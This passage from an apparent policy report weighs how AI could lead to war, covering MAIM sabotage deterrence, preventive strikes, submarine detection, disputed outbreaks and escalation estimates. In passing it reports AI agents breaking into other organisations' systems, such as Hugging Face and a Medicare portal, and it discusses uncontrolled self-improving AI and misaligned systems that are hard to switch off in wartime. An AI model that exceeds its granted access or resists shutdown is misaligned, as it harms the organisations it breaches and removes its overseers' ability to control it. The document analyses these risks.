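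Pruet and colleagues also explain why a small technical gain might have an abrupt effect. Some military moves look attractive but turn out to be traps several steps later. A state whose software plans just far enough ahead to detect such a trap can set it for a rival whose software does not. The researchers do not say whether gradual or abrupt change is more likely. They mainly want more research and closer cooperation between governments and AI companies, which would also serve OpenAI's interests.

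Governments have faced this choice before, over nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, which lasted until 1949. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear sites, but President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb that October. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and neither country went to war in response. These cases suggest that states mostly attack a weapons programme when its owner is too weak to hit back hard. In the worked example, A prefers peace once its losses from war would exceed 0.5, and a nuclear reply would cause far greater losses than that.

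Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also conclude that such a war is unlikely. Their paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They think a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A state that already had AGI might be more confident of winning. But the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not go to war to keep it.

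### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the temptation to attack to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The threat of sabotage should deter governments from trying.

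In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against its critics. They argue that no government would trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They also argue that sabotage is possible, because the most advanced AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide underground easily. They particularly want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. This could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one, or produce a system that nobody controls.

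The worked example shows why sabotage could appeal to A as an alternative to war. If sabotage reliably kept A's chance of winning at 0.5, war in the next period would be worth 0.8 to A instead of 0. Peace could then be worth as much as 1.8, so A would have no reason to fight now.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but a state following MAIM would act before its rival had attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They wrote in September 2025, three months after American and Israeli air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. By March 2026, Iran was firing drones at data centres in the Gulf, so the comparison no longer helps their case much.

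### Can spies tell how close a rival is?

A government that sabotages only dangerous AI projects must be able to recognise them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres, which spies can count most easily, are poor measures of progress. Better algorithms can matter just as much, and satellites can't photograph them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American policymakers from two administrations said they were surprised.

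Overestimating and underestimating a rival's AI progress are both dangerous. In the essay's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what it believes is a superintelligence project, but China is only building a national cloud computing service. In the opposite case, American spies miss a new kind of AI model, and the United States responds too late.

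Suppose that A does not know whether B's breakthrough will succeed. Peace is worth up to 1.8 to A if the breakthrough fails and up to 1.0 if it succeeds, so A should attack only if it puts the chance of success above 62.5%. At 50%, peace could be worth 1.4, and A can wait. If A's intelligence agency misreads a shipment of chips and raises its estimate to 75%, peace is worth at most 1.2, and A should attack.

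Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopted MAIM. They also think most forecasts allow months or years between the start of recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They want inspections and other checks to make progress easier to see. The first point is fair, but it means MAIM would be least reliable in a secretive race, when governments would need it most. Spying on laboratories could also make matters worse, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal the research too.

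There is a related dispute about where to draw the line. As Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out, nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* makes a clearly communicated red line one of the conditions for deterrence and concludes that the proposal, as it stands, does not meet those conditions. (MIRI is a Californian institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence.)

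Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion is a usable red line and that vague threats can work too. They observe that nobody has knocked out the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though Washington has never specified exactly which attack would bring a nuclear response. But attackers may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A blackout is also easy to notice, whereas AI companies hand research over to their systems gradually, and outsiders would struggle to tell when people had stopped making the important decisions.

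Some critics doubt that there will be a single moment when a state has good reason to strike. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and a military advantage. If he is right, the gradual version of the worked example applies and preventive war makes little sense. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, worries instead about a long period in which neither side knows how far the other has got. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, she suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Both arguments could be right, because gradual progress reduces the incentive to attack only if each side can tell that it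 is gradual.

### Bombing a data centre, and the day after

Even a government that knew everything about its rival's AI program might be unable to stop it. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A saboteur might need to disable only the few sites that can train the largest models, but would have to do so before training finished, because the owner can copy a finished model's files to another country in an afternoon.

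Iran's attacks on Amazon provide some evidence for both views. They disabled one facility for months, but having several buildings helped Amazon limit the disruption in March.

Supporters and critics of MAIM therefore want data centres built in opposite ways. They disagree about whether a government would fear a rival's project more or less if it could not destroy it. Under MAIM, data centres would be built away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would not be hardened so heavily that a rival takes it for a bid for dominance. Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend them, because a rival has less reason to attack what it cannot destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to discourage attack. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that heavily defended, secret projects would cause panic.

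The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter a rival. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so it might as well continue. If sabotage stopped four projects in five, a government that kept going would still have a one-in-five chance of success, compared with none if it gave up. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. The threat could push a rival towards safer methods and force it to spend money on protection, and a rival that ignored every warning would reveal its intentions.

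The most serious objection to sabotage is about what it could lead to. Rehman and colleagues call the threat unilateral and coercive, and they worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Mazarr warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja consider the bid for dominance to be the aggression, and sabotage to be self-defence that starts with mild measures and escalates only if those fail. The targets of sabotage would probably not see it as self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

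Covert sabotage has sometimes ended without fighting. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran did not respond with military force. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and took months to understand why its machines were breaking.

MAIM would also make ordinary AI incidents more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. But governments that expected sabotage would suspect it in every accident, including a fire in a Chinese data centre started by a faulty battery or a training run that failed because of a programming error. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had instead broken into a Chinese AI laboratory while Beijing was expecting American sabotage, Chinese officials would have had good reason to think the sabotage had begun.

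### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could also upset the balance of power through discoveries in other sciences, such as a way to find the submarines and trucks on which nuclear-armed states hide some of their missiles. A state that expected to lose this protection might use its missiles early, which is the danger Posen described. It might also attack the rival's research or give local commanders authority to launch.

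As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. That would bring a century's worth of progress by 2040. Before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had first deployed, detection technology would be 50 years beyond what planners had expected that submarine to face at the end of its working life. Pruet and colleagues report that expert opinion ranges from Microsoft's goal of fitting 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25 to a warning that AI could slow science by helping researchers make good predictions from wrong theories.

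Pruet and colleagues use superconductors to show how a discovery could matter. Superconductors can detect the tiny disturbance that a metal hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, but they need extreme cold. AI may help find ones that work at higher temperatures, which would be easier to use at sea. As of February 2026, the researchers knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

Physics limits how far away even a better sensor can detect a submarine. The magnetic disturbance from a submarine weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor that works at 1 km must become 1,000 times more sensitive to work at 10 km. At that range, waves and natural changes in the magnetic field may hide the signal. Software can pick a faint signal out of noise, but only if the signal reaches the sensor. Even with a range of 10 km, each sensor would cover only about 314 square kilometres, so a patrol area of 10 million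 square kilometres would need roughly 32,000 of them. That might be possible with cheap drones, but nobody could deploy that many unnoticed.

An attacker would also have to find every submarine at once. If a navy had five submarines at sea and an enemy had an independent 90% chance of tracking each one, the enemy would have only a 59% chance of tracking them all. A single surviving American missile submarine could retaliate with about 20 missiles, each carrying several warheads. Britain has less margin because it normally has only one missile submarine on patrol.

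Mobile missiles on land are easier to see but can move while an attack is on its way. If a missile took half an hour to arrive, a launcher travelling at 60 km/h could by then be anywhere within 30 km of its starting point, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. An attacker could reduce that area by watching the launcher continuously and steering the missile in flight. The defender could respond with tunnels, decoys and random routes.

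In an essay for Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon concludes that AGI will not make a disarming first strike reliable, because no state could test such an attack under real conditions and the defender could hide its weapons or deliver them in other ways. The physics supports his conclusion for large nuclear forces, but less clearly for a country with only a few launchers. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike would never have worked.

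Secrecy makes that fear worse. Pruet and colleagues note that a rival may be unable to see discoveries made inside a data centre. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic, and kept its work secret for years after others had published the idea. A new way to detect submarines would be hard to keep secret, because a state would have to build and deploy thousands of sensors. A method of breaking military codes would give less warning, because a state could use it on the same computers it used to find it. The victim might not learn of the method until the enemy sent a forged order.

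### An outbreak nobody can explain

AI-assisted biology could produce an incident whose cause is disputed. Suppose B's laboratories use AI to study dangerous infectious diseases, and an unfamiliar illness then appears in A. It might have come from an animal, escaped from a laboratory by accident, or been the work of a small group misusing AI, or it might be a weapon. In the first weeks, A's hospitals would see much the same thing in each case.

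Both governments could then make the suspicion worse while acting sensibly. B might seal the laboratory and withhold its records to protect secrets or avoid embarrassment, which would look like guilt. If B's scientists used AI to design a vaccine unusually fast, officials in A might wonder whether the scientists had known about the disease in advance. If A vaccinated its soldiers first, B might think A was preparing its own biological attack.

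Earlier investigations show how long the truth can take:

| Event | Early explanation or accusation | Later finding | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Soviet officials blamed tainted meat | The anthrax came from a Soviet military laboratory | 13 years until Russia's president admitted it |
| "Yellow rain" in South-East Asia, 1981 | The United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons | Most independent scientists think it was bee droppings | Several years, and Washington never withdrew the charge |
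| Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | Some officials suspected Iraq or al-Qaeda | The FBI blamed an American government scientist | Nearly seven years |
| COVID-19, 2019 | American and Chinese officials accused each other's countries | No agreed answer | Still unresolved |

Scientists can often establish roughly when and where an outbreak began by comparing samples and tracing the first patients. At Sverdlovsk, American and Russian researchers mapped where the victims had been and found that these places lay downwind of the military laboratory. But to learn whether a particular laboratory had held the pathogen, investigators need its records, its samples and truthful accounts from its staff, and the accused government controls access to all three. In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert group said that the available evidence favoured an animal origin for COVID-19, but that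 it could not rule out a laboratory accident without information that China had not provided.

Investigators cannot tell from biological evidence alone whether someone released a pathogen on purpose. They might find the answer in messages, orders or a suspect's conversations with a chatbot, but a model running on a private computer may leave no record that its developer can search.

COVID-19 is also the best evidence that a disputed outbreak need not lead to armed conflict. It caused more than seven million recorded deaths, and no government used force over its origin. Bombing a laboratory would not cure people who are already ill, and a disease that spreads everywhere is a poor weapon because it also harms the state that released it. The risk would be higher if the illness struck only one side's forces during a crisis. In March 2020 an outbreak on the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt*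 infected more than 1,000 sailors and kept the ship out of action for about two months. If that had happened during a confrontation over Taiwan, some American officials would probably have suspected an attack.

Fearon thinks AGI is more likely to threaten security by giving individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction than by causing war between great powers. But the first danger could lead to the second if a small group caused an outbreak and one government blamed another for it.

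The best evidence on how much AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The researchers gave 153 novices laboratory tasks and let about half of them use language models as well as the internet. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The group with models did somewhat better on most of the tasks. The researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their data were also consistent with anything from a small disadvantage to more than double the chance of success.

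The result is modestly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but the trial did not test newer models and cannot show how much AI helps trained biologists. The result could also shift suspicion toward governments after an outbreak. If officials believe that a beginner with a chatbot could not have caused it, they will look for professionals, and governments employ many of the professionals who work with dangerous pathogens.

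## How likely is war from an AI incident?

A disputed outbreak, a stray AI agent or a false intelligence report could lead to war, though each may be very unlikely to. Nobody has documented an armed conflict caused by an AI incident, so researchers can't work out a rate by counting past cases. Instead, they have compared AI with older causes of war, asked experts for probabilities and run games with human players.

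### Six ways AI could cause a war

Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND addressed this question for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Their article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, examines six hypotheses, which the table lists using RAND's summary. The real cases beside them do not come from their article.

| Hypothesis | How it could lead to war | A real case that comes close |
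|---|---|---|
| Shifts in the balance of power | A state that gains a big advantage from AI sees a chance to attack | America's nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, when it did not attack the Soviet Union |
| Preventive war | A state attacks before a rival gains such an advantage | Israel's bombing of two reactors, which did not lead to war |
| Lower costs of aggression | War looks cheaper in lives and money | Drone shootdowns, which have drawn mild responses |
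| Upheaval at home | Leaders turn public anger against a foreign enemy | Argentina's invasion of the Falklands, a doubtful example of diversionary war |
| Accidental actions | An AI system takes military action that nobody intended | The AI break-ins of 2026, which were not military and led to no known confrontation |
| Distorted decisions | An AI adviser gives leaders false or very aggressive advice | The false report about a Chinese ship, which officials caught before anyone boarded |

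Burdette and colleagues conclude that these scenarios are unlikely to trigger a major war directly. They argue that leaders are still restrained by the same things as in the past. Leaders usually try to manage a crisis, nuclear weapons make aggression very dangerous, and institutions, human oversight and crisis procedures add protection. The cases in the table fit that view fairly well, but six cases chosen to match six headings cannot show how often such situations go wrong.

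Their conclusion does not rule out a smaller armed conflict, such as a brief exchange of missiles, or a war that AI makes more likely without triggering it directly. Of the six hypotheses, only accidental actions and distorted decisions begin with an AI incident. In the other four, leaders can choose to fight even when AI works exactly as intended.

It is also uncertain how reassuring the past should be. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that none of the Cold War's many proxy conflicts became a war between the great powers. They attribute this to successful, "and sometimes barely successful", management of a risk that was high throughout. The absence of such a war is compatible with a high risk. If the chance of a war between the United States and the Soviet Union had been 6.6% every year, they would still have had about a one in twenty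 chance of avoiding one for 44 years.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war "anytime soon", but Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could trigger one during a crisis. They disagree partly about what it means to start a war. If a president orders a strike because software misread a radar signal, some people will blame the software and others the president. Who is to blame hardly matters for prevention, because correcting either the software's mistake or the president's would have stopped the strike.

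### What 272 AI experts expect

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to estimate the danger from 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts considered one future in which governments and companies carried on as they were, and another in which they took practical precautions.

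Three of the risks bear closely on armed conflict:

| Risk | What it covers | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI that can, for example, deceive people, design weapons or break into computers, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% without new precautions, and above 10% with them |
| Competitive dynamics | Companies or states racing to deploy AI and releasing unsafe systems | 16.6% without new precautions, and no more than 10% with them |
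| Weapons and cyberattacks | People deliberately using AI to attack or to build weapons | Above 10% even with precautions |

These alarming numbers are probabilities of catastrophe, not of war. None of the 24 categories is war itself, and either a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. A cyberattack ten times as costly as NotPetya would reach the financial threshold without any armed conflict. The panelists were specialists in AI and may know much less about how governments behave in a crisis.

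The estimates are also hard to combine. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new precautions, and the other six more than 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 89%. But the categories overlap heavily. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the combined chance might be far lower. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. The study is better evidence of which risks worry AI experts most than of how large any of them is.

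### Do people escalate when a rival has AI?

A game can at least show what people do. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on two crisis games from early 2023 with 29 players, each of whom had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised an invented nuclear power, Green State, whose ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. The organisers had scripted Purple's moves in advance, so it escalated whatever the players did:

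1. A crisis began over the ally's waters. Each player picked three responses from a list of 24, which included diplomatic, economic and military options as well as influence campaigns.
2. Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in the allied country, killing up to 20 of its personnel and four of Green's military advisers.
3. Purple used conventional weapons to strike Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

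Organisers randomly assigned the players to two groups. They gave one group an estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, and told the other that nobody knew. Everything else was the same.

In the first round, the two groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference. Both mixed military measures with other kinds of pressure and looked for ways to calm the crisis. The players who did not know about Purple's AI wanted more diplomatic contact, because they thought each side would be safer if it understood the other's systems. Players in both groups worried that Purple's software might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack.

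CSIS concludes that the balance of AI capabilities probably does not change how risky a crisis seems to the people managing it. That is plausible, but a game with only 29 players could easily fail to detect a real effect. For example, if 8 of 15 players in one group and 4 of 14 in the other had chosen force, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The game tested whether people fear a rival's AI. It did not include an AI system that failed or gave players false information, so it provides little evidence about AI incidents.

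Another reason for calm, according to CSIS, is that wars are rare, so software trained on past crises should seldom predict one. The argument makes sense for a program that calculates probabilities from historical records, but it is less convincing for language models, which have often recommended force in simulated crises.

CSIS is more worried about what happens after fighting starts. Each side would want to destroy the sensors and computers that guide the other's weapons, and might blind its rival so thoroughly that an automated system for nuclear retaliation was activated. CSIS also expects ignorance about a rival's algorithms to make escalation more likely once fighting has started, but not before.

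### Multiplying the links

An event tree is a way to estimate the chance of an unlikely outcome by breaking it into steps and multiplying the estimated chances of those steps. The one below follows two rival states that have 20 AI incidents a year between them. All its numbers are invented. Each percentage is the chance of a step if the one before it has happened.

| Step | Calm period | Crisis |
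|---|---|---|
| Officials read the incident as a hostile act by the rival | 10% | 30% |
| Their government responds with force | 10% | 30% |
| The exchange grows into sustained fighting | 5% | 15% |
| All three steps | 0.05% | 1.35% |

In a calm year, 20 incidents that each have a 0.05% chance of leading to war would cause an average of 0.01 wars, or one every hundred years. In a crisis, each of the three steps from incident to war is three times as likely, so an incident is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as likely to lead to war.

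If one month of the year is a crisis and incidents occur at a steady pace, that month has about 1.67 incidents and contributes 0.0225 expected wars. The other eleven months together contribute 0.0092. The year's total is 0.032, more than three times that of a calm year, and about 71% of it comes from the crisis month. Halving the chance of any one step during the crisis would reduce the year's risk more than preventing every incident in the other eleven months.

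An analyst who used only each step's average chance over the year (11.7%, 11.7% and 5.8%) would underestimate the risk. Multiplying these together, then by 20 incidents, gives 0.016 wars, half the correct figure. The estimate is too low because it treats the steps as unrelated, when all three get worse in the same month. If each step had its bad month at a different time of year, the total would be 0.015 wars.

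The steps will probably worsen together, because during a crisis officials already suspect the rival, forces are ready to act and everyone has less time to check. AI can add to several of these problems at once. Slovic and Lin argue that in a crisis it could amplify leaders' mental blind spots, speed up escalation and overload decision-makers with information. Too much information makes a false report harder to catch, and faster escalation leaves less time to correct the response.

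Leaders may also become more careful when war is close, as the Americans did when they held off retaliating for the spy plane shot down over Cuba. The last step would then become less likely in a crisis. If its chance fell to 2% while the chances of the first two rose to 30% each, an incident would be 3.6 times as dangerous as in a calm period, instead of 27 times. The result depends heavily on whether fear of war restrains leaders after the first shots, and the evidence on this comes mostly from crises in which both sides knew who had fired.

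The tree is a poor forecast. No study has measured any of its three chances for a calm period, and a threefold error in each would not be surprising. If all three were three times too high, the true rate would be one war in 2,700 years, and if they were three times too low, it would be one in less than four years.

### How conflict makes further incidents likelier

The event tree also uses a fixed number of incidents, but fighting may increase that number. Kempkey and colleagues examine this for civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside direct war between great powers. Such conflicts are common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project, recorded 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946.

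War encourages armed forces to use AI before it is ready. A commander who is losing ground has less patience for safety tests and may accept a system that is fast but hard to control. If a country has lost many officials and officers, AI may take over their work in intelligence or planning, which gives a misaligned system more information and more power to act. The confusion of war also makes faults harder to notice, and switching the system off may seem too dangerous during an attack.

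Kempkey and colleagues consider this the most speculative part of their argument, and there are reasons to doubt it. Soldiers have strong reason to want predictable weapons. Heavy use also exposes faults that tests miss, and AI may help outsiders monitor a war. The whole argument depends on highly capable systems reaching the countries and armed groups that are fighting.

They are more confident that smaller conflicts make a great-power war more likely. They describe three ways this could happen:

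- Great powers may back opposite sides and then find it hard to abandon them. India and Pakistan, for example, now have rival great powers behind them.
- Disinformation and changing alliances can damage trust between great powers that are not fighting.
- Armed forces can test new AI weapons in a small war, which alarms other states and speeds up an arms race.

AI could make the first of these worse by shortening the time a patron has to restrain its ally. The false report about the Chinese ship also came out of a smaller war, the one with Iran.

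For direct escalation, Kempkey and colleagues use a formula much like the event tree. It multiplies the rate of smaller conflicts by the chances that great powers join opposite sides, that this leads to escalation, and that efforts to calm things down fail. They judge whether each factor will probably rise or fall but do not put a number on the total. When they call an increase likely, they are fairly sure of its direction, but the increase could still be tiny. They draw the modest conclusion, which seems right, that researchers should not assume smaller wars matter far less than a direct clash between great powers.

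Even simple feedback from conflict to incidents changes the event tree's estimate substantially. If the crisis doubled the number of incidents in its month, the expected number of wars from that month would rise from 0.0225 to 0.045. The total for the year would rise from 0.032 to 0.054, and the crisis month would account for 83% of it.

### What a war between the United States and China would cost

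A small chance of war can still deserve a lot of attention if the war would be bad enough. Three well-known estimates of how bad a war could be concern the United States and China. David Gompert and colleagues at RAND published *War with China* in 2016. Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran 24 wargames for *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). In 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated the effects of a war over Taiwan and of a blockade.

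| Estimate | Assumed conflict | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gompert and colleagues | A year of intense conventional fighting, mostly in the western Pacific | China's output falls by 25% to 35% and America's by 5% to 10% |
| Cancian and colleagues | China invades Taiwan in 2026, the United States intervenes, and they fight for about three weeks | Typically about 3,200 American and 10,000 Chinese troops killed, and two American aircraft carriers lost |
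| Bloomberg Economics, war | A war that cuts off Taiwan's chips and much of China's trade | World output falls by about 10%, or $10 trillion, in the first year |
| Bloomberg Economics, blockade | A Chinese blockade of Taiwan without a full war | World output falls by about 5% in the first year |

The estimates differ mainly because they describe different wars. The wargames' death counts cover only a few weeks and exclude civilians. Gompert and colleagues also wrote before AI made Taiwan's most advanced chips as valuable as they are now. Yet their estimate of China's loss is up to twice Bloomberg's 17%, so the economic figures are rough even when two models cover the same length of time.

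If the two states in the event tree were the United States and China, and a war cost $10 trillion, the invented inputs would imply an average loss of $100 billion in a calm year and about $320 billion in a year with one crisis month. With one incident a year instead of 20, the average loss in a calm year would be $5 billion, which would still justify spending a good deal on prevention. None of the three estimates includes the use of nuclear weapons, which could kill more people in an hour than three weeks of fighting did in the wargames.

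## Which capacities inside a country keep an incident contained?

A government can spend money on making AI systems safer, but it has little control over the systems that a rival's companies build. It has more control over how fast its own investigators work, whether its power grid can run without software, and who has to agree before its forces shoot. Preparing in these areas can prevent a war even after an AI system has failed.

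### Measuring how well a society copes

Tests of an AI model reveal little about how much harm it would do in a particular country. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring the country as well, under three headings:

- Vulnerability means background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on online services.
- Coping capacity is what a society has for absorbing a shock and recovering from it in the immediate aftermath, such as emergency teams and stocks of medicine.
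- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures that make shocks rarer or less harmful, such as training cybersecurity specialists or making DNA suppliers screen their orders.

Nobody can observe these capacities directly, so the framework uses measurable indicators instead. Gandhi and colleagues tried it on Australia with public data. The table shows a few of the results.

| Heading | Indicator | Australia | Comparison |
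|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Businesses with ten or more staff that suffered a cyberattack | 30.5% | 19.5% on average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries |
| Vulnerability | Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 | OECD average of 4.6 |
| Coping | Health supply chain, including emergency stockpiles | 61.1% on a health security index | 15th in the world |
| Adaptive | Government bodies that met required cybersecurity practices in 2024 | 15% | None |

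The main difficulty for Gandhi and colleagues was that they had not defined how resilient a country should be and had no scores for other countries, so they did not give Australia an overall grade. Single figures can also be misleading. A high rate of reported cyberattacks may mean that Australian firms suffer more attacks or that they are better at noticing them. An international index put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, although only 15% of government bodies met the required practices.

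The trial did identify cybersecurity across government as a weakness, and the government's systems later missed the OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal. This is only one case, and the 15% figure does not show whether the agency running the portal met the rules. Australia also had a 24-hour cyber response centre and a platform for sharing threat data in real time, but neither could help until someone noticed the breach.

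The framework covers the misuse of AI in cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control over AI, but thought the definitions were too undeveloped. They did not include armed conflict, so applying their headings to it extends their work and requires extra indicators, because a country could restore its electricity within an hour and still bomb a party that didn't cause the outage.

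### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts protective measures by when they take effect. Avoidance makes harmful use of AI less likely, defence stops that use from causing an initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows. All three adapt to AI systems that already exist. Controlling which systems exist gets harder as more organisations can afford to build them. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price.

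The shipping firm's agent from the first section shows the difference. The firm could avoid the break-in by not giving its agent a way to log in to other organisations' systems. The port could defend itself by freezing any account that changes 100 bookings in a minute. If the agent got through anyway, staff could remedy the harm by working from a paper list.

Bernardi and colleagues mention that cyberattacks on infrastructure could provoke international conflict, but they do not discuss this further. If the aim is to prevent war, most of what a government does after discovering a break-in counts as remedy. Punishment, one of their forms of avoidance, does little to prevent accidents, although the prospect of a large fine may make an agent's operator more careful.

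### Five capacities and the links they can break

No study has tested the following five capacities together. The match with the links is an inference from separate cases.

| Capacity | Link it can break | How it can fail | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled sources and independent review of AI-made intelligence | Perception | Reviewers skim the label or ask the same chatbot | Share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch |
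| Fast attribution | Attribution | Investigators quickly name the wrong culprit | Hours needed to identify the operator in drills, and the share of confident answers that are right |
| Manual fallback for power and payments | Perception and response | Staff have forgotten how to use it | Hours that essential services keep running without automation in a yearly test |
| Credible public refutation | Response | Secrecy delays it, or people distrust the government | Minutes until an authenticated denial, and the share of people who believe it |
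| Legal and political checks on the use of force | Response, on either side | Lawmakers see only the government's version | Share of planned operations in which someone outside the chain of command saw the original evidence |

A label on an intelligence report would show which parts came from a language model and which documents support them. A second analyst would read those documents before learning what the first analyst concluded. The officials who planned to board the Chinese ship apparently had no such label.

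An older failure shows why sources matter. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one Iraqi defector, known as Curveball, whom the CIA had not interviewed. Some CIA officers doubted him, but the secretary of state didn't know this when he presented Curveball's claims to the United Nations. Since 2007 a directive has required American analysts to describe the sources behind their reports. The false ship report went out despite the directive, so such a rule probably needs someone to enforce it.

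An investigation can give leaders a reason to wait. After the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank in March 2010, killing 46 sailors, experts from several countries spent about eight weeks establishing that a North Korean torpedo had sunk it. South Korea then cut off most trade with the North but did not strike back. Fear of a war close to Seoul surely mattered more to that decision, but the investigation gave the government a respectable reason to delay it.

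Fast attribution is dangerous if it is wrong. Malicious software disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, and parts of its code pointed to North Korea. Researchers later found that somebody had planted those clues, and the United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. An indicator based on speed alone would rank investigators who quickly blamed North Korea above those who took longer and found that the clues were false.

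Manual fallbacks reduce both the harm and the urgency of an incident. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff restored it within hours, partly by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. A company that removes its manual controls to save money loses this option. In a July 2026 RAND paper on AI accidents, Jackson recommends keeping such fallbacks despite the cost of maintaining them. He also wants data centres to be able to shut down one customer's harmful AI system without cutting off the others, and officials to check in advance whether they have the legal power to order such a shutdown. If a government can stop an AI agent on its territory within an hour, a rival could lose its best argument for bombing the data centre.

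Jackson points out that most resilience measures do not depend on knowing who caused an incident. A hospital generator works equally well after sabotage or a software fault. For much the same reason, players in RAND's exercise with an unknown attacker agreed on strengthening infrastructure even though they disagreed about whom to confront.

Public refutation works best when the audience expects the lie. In early March 2022, Ukraine's government warned that Russia might release a fake video of President Zelensky surrendering. One appeared on 16 March, and Zelensky soon answered with a video of his own. There is no sign that Ukrainian troops obeyed the fake, though that may be partly because it was crude. Bernardi and colleagues suggest using content provenance, a record of where a picture or recording came from and how people have edited it. Such a record can support a genuine denial, but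 it cannot make people trust a government that has often lied to them.

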